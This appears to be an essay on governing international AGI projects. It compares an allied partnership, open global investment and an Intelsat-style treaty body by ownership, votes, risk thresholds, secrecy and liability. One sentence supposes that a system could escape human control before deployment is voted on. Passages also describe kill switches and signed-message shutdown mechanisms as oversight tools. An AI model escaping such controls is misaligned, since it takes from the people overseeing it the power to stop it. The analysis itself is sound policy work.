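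The threshold in the table falls as more countries join because they all share the same total gain. If the project became more valuable with each new member, so that everyone in the member countries still gained $303,000, the threshold would stay at 2.5%. The first case applies to gains that members have to divide, such as a monopoly's profits, and the second to gains they can all use, such as a new medicine.

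For disasters that kill only some people, the effect of wider membership depends on where the victims live. In the earlier example, a purely national owner would run any risk of killing ten million people, all of them foreign. If the ten million all lived in another member country, the shared owner would accept a risk of up to 46%, the same as an impartial owner. But if they could live anywhere outside the United States, only about 5% of them would be citizens of the eight allies, and the shared owner would accept a risk of up to about 94%. The real figure might be higher, because the people most exposed to a military system usually live in countries that no Western alliance would admit, such as Iran.

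### Three designs

Belfield's US-led partnership is modelled on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who helped pay for it and got tiered access. The US government, its allies and the leading AI and chip companies would build one huge computing cluster and, if a pilot went well, absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield considers giving each country a veto, an equal vote or a vote based on what it pays. Any of these could leave the US government deadlocked or outvoted, so it would more likely make the decisions itself, while allies could object or leave.

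In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to buyers worldwide. Foreign governments, including rival ones, could also invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom's example includes special shares with 10 or 1,000 votes each, which might be available only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

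Forethought's design for an international AGI project copies Intelsat, the organization that ran the first global satellite network. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban large training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI.

| | Allied partnership | Open global investment | "Intelsat for AGI" |
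| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns it | The United States, allied governments and companies | Shareholders anywhere | The United States 52%, other founders 15%, other countries and investors the rest |
| Who votes | The American government decides after consulting allies | Shareholders, some with extra votes | Governments, in proportion to their stakes |
| Who can stop a training run | The American government | The company, or the host government by law | The United States by its majority; founders' leaders also have access to kill switches |
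| Who gets the gains | The United States first, then allies and companies | Shareholders, and the governments that tax them | Owners, including 10% set aside for countries that follow the rules |

Under Forethought's split, the United States would keep $52 trillion of the $100 trillion but still risk all its citizens' lives, so its threshold would fall from 2.5% to about 1.3%. The other founders would share $15 trillion among 420 million people, which gives them a threshold of about 0.3%. At a 1% risk, the United States would want to go ahead and its partners would not. Whether the project went ahead would depend on whether the voting rules required the partners' consent.

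The American majority is enough for most decisions. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five other founders. Deploying a model counts as a major decision, but starting a training run does not. The partners would still have some influence over training, because the project must follow a safety policy approved with two-thirds of the votes. That policy would have to be strict, since a system could escape human control before anyone voted to deploy it.

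If all their governments followed the rules, people outside the founding countries would each get about $1,300 from the 10% set aside, compared with about $158,000 for each American. They could lose as much as anyone in a catastrophe, so they would have reason to object to almost any risk, but non-members have no vote.

Many other plans use the name "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member governments jointly fund and run. *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* cites the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, which counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label. Their aims range from testing models to building them. According to the paper, a new public lab would probably stay two or three generations behind the leading developers unless those developers pause.

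Europe is about to test that prediction. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint research laboratory with the European Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, and governments will provide computing time (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)). The lab should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The seven countries have about 270 million people, fewer than the United States, so a shared owner doesn't always take harm to more people into account than a single country would. OpenAI was recently seeking about thirty times the lab's €800 million from private investors in one round, so the lab is unlikely to face the most dangerous decisions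 soon.

### Foreign money and foreign lives

Selling shares abroad would not change a firm's threshold, and neither would selling a minority stake to the government. If Indian investors bought a tenth of the firm in the first example, the firm would have a reason to protect their $100 billion stake, but no new reason to protect the hundreds of millions of Indians who own no shares.

Bostrom's partial answer is that AGI could affect shareholders in ways unrelated to profit, and the company would probably take this into account. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. A shareholder who stood to gain $10,000, and valued their own life at $11.8 million, would accept a risk of death of less than 0.1%. One who stood to gain $1 billion would accept almost any risk at that value, though billionaires presumably value their own lives more highly. Votes come with shares, so the investors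 with the most to gain also have the most votes. Small investors often own shares through funds and leave the voting to the fund managers. Bostrom notes that three fund companies control about a quarter of the votes in the biggest American corporations.

A foreign government could consider its citizens' lives when voting its shares, but with at most 20% it would need allies to win. So in this model the main protection against a catastrophe is the host government, which could still ban a product or shut down development. Foreign investment might make the host stricter. If foreigners owned half of an American company, half the profits would go abroad before tax while Americans faced the same risk, and the government's threshold would be about 1.3%.

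The promises needed to attract those investors could have the opposite effect. Bostrom wants the host to promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to seize the company or tax it punitively. Germany had made treaty promises to foreign energy investors before it decided to close its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, brought a claim under the treaty, and in 2021 Germany agreed to pay it about €1.4 billion. A government that expected to pay that much for stopping an AGI company would be slower to stop it, unless the treaty made an exception for safety.

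Bostrom still prefers the model because of the likely alternatives. An American national project would exclude 95.8% of humanity from ownership, whereas under the model anyone with some savings and a broker could buy shares. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, Bostrom puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. This is a fair point about who would get rich, but it doesn't show whose deaths the owner would take into account.

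The other reasons are more practical. Company law already exists and investors trust it, so nobody has to wait for a new treaty. Rich and powerful people in rival countries would have money in the project, so they would have less reason to sabotage it. The company and the government could also check each other, which is harder when the government owns the lab. Bostrom accepts that the poor would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less over a Manhattan Project.

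### What Intelsat's members could block

Intelsat shows how much say a dominant country has given its partners. The United States could have built a satellite network alone in the early 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States chose a shared one mainly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. The United States kept the United Nations and the developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. It signed the first agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964, two years after Congress set up an American company, COMSAT, to lead the work.

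Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, measured by long-distance telephone traffic. The Americans counted calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico and began with 60.1% of the votes. New members would dilute everyone's share, but the rules guaranteed the Americans at least 50.5%. COMSAT also managed the system.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. The other members held 39.9% at the start, so they could block one of these decisions only if members with more than two-thirds of the non-American votes refused. For some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but could not stop it if those three sided with the United States. Nobody could pass anything against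 the United States. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

In 1973, permanent agreements capped the American vote in Intelsat at 40%. COMSAT handed over management during the following years, and members could set up regional networks more easily. The United States had promised in 1964 to renegotiate, and both sides had expected its technological lead to shrink. Intelsat later lost business to those networks and to undersea cables, and its members privatized it in 2001.

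An AGI project might go differently, because if AI speeds up AI research, the leading country's advantage could grow and it would need its partners less each year. Forethought's draft treaty delays the permanent terms until as late as five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might have little reason to accept a smaller vote.

Intelsat is also weak evidence about caution. A failed satellite cost its owners money but hardly endangered anyone in the member countries, so the members had little reason to argue about risks to life. The vote on launches is still a useful precedent, because a launch, like a training run, is an expensive step that members can approve or refuse in advance.

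### Speed, secrecy and the leading member

A project that has to consult nine governments may fall behind one that doesn't. Even the F-35 programme, which the United States leads, became notorious for delays and overspending. Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory could match the speed of a company. But shared ownership is partly meant to slow development. Delay is harmful when the members need to stop quickly and cannot agree to, so the best rule would make a training run hard to start but easy to halt.

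Technology could help enforce such a rule. Bostrom describes data centres that keep running only while enough countries send them signed messages, so a large enough group could shut them down by withholding the messages. He mainly wants this mechanism to stop a host government from seizing the company, but it would work just as well against a dangerous training run. Belfield's proposal on chip controls describes chips that would begin a training run only after every party had approved it.

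Leaks are harder to deal with. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the Soviet Union's most important spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee whom Britain had sent there. A shared AGI project would have staff from more countries and something even more valuable to steal. Belfield proposes putting the computers in the United States and letting the American security services guard them. Forethought would encrypt the finished model and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

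Belfield's method of guarding against spies makes it easier for the leading member to take over, because the country that guards the building can also lock its partners out. Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In 1943 the United States promised Britain that neither would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, and Britain consented in July 1945. In 1946 Congress cut off nearly all sharing of nuclear secrets, and in 1948 Britain gave up its veto.

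Allies would have more leverage over AGI than Britain had, since Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential for making the best chips. But that leverage is greatest before the project has its chips. An ally that left later could refuse to supply the next generation, but the existing chips would go on running in American data centres. Forethought proposes placing half the computers in other member countries, which the partners could then keep if they left, but this might not be enough if the American half was already running a system that could outthink them.

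### Countries left outside

Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable. A successful alliance without China might therefore leave it facing a richer and better-supplied opponent than the United States alone, and China might speed up in response. Belfield replies that several governments could hardly plan a surprise attack in secret, so China would have less to fear from them than from one government. Their larger lead would also give them time for safety work, if they used it for that.

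The other designs offer outsiders a share. Forethought would invite China to join later, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding members to make that easier. Countries that obeyed the limits on training would receive money and access to AI, while the rest would lose all AI-related trade. Bostrom would let China buy up to a fifth of an American company.

Money alone would probably not slow a rival much. The American state in the earlier race example accepts a 7.5% risk when a rival has a 50% chance of winning and its victory would cost the state $400 trillion. If the state owned a fifth of the rival's project, the risk it accepts would fall only to 7.25%, because its $20 trillion share is small next to that loss. If the shares also gave it enough influence to halve the loss, the accepted risk would fall to 4.75%. Bostrom concedes that shares are not enough at present to make America's rivals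 give up their own projects, though they might reduce the urgency.

A single project with no competitors would also be very powerful. Forethought lists this among its main worries about an international project, but still thinks a coalition is less likely than a single country to produce a dictatorship, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. The Manhattan Project had few checks, and Bostrom points out that Vice President Harry Truman did not know about it until he became president. Checks between members protect other countries less, since nine governments could agree to use the system against a country without a vote.

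### Giving foreigners a voice without a share

Countries can also gain some protection against a project they don't own. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires a government planning a project such as a nuclear power station to notify any country the project might seriously harm. The public there must get the same chance to comment as the public at home. The government must take the comments into account, though it can still go ahead with the project. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

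A treaty on AI could go further and ban certain projects. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would forbid anyone to build superintelligence, whether the owner was a firm, a state or an alliance. Other countries could help enforce such limits, and Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* suggests that they act as independent testers of models and neutral inspectors. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and could use it to seek common limits, but Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, notes that this effort needs both the United States and China to take part.

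Liability would put foreign deaths directly into the owner's calculation, even if the victims had no shares or votes. If a state had to pay $11.8 million for each of the ten million foreigners its project might kill, the bill would be $118 trillion, and the state's threshold would fall from 100% to 46%, the same as the impartial figure. However, $118 trillion is nearly four years of American output. If the state could or would pay at most one year's output, about $31 trillion, its threshold would be about 76%.

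States have accepted this kind of duty for objects they launch into space. A 1972 convention requires the launching country to pay for any damage the object does on the ground abroad, even if nobody was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid half in 1981.

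After Chernobyl, by contrast, no foreign government won compensation from the Soviet Union, which had not joined either of the main treaties on nuclear liability. Foreign victims of an American AI project could face the same problem, because sovereign immunity would limit what they could claim in American courts. Their governments might not be able to sue on their behalf either, since the United States withdrew in the 1980s its general consent to being sued at the International Court of Justice. It can still consent to being sued under a particular treaty, so an agreement on AI would need to name a court and set up a fund before anything went wrong.
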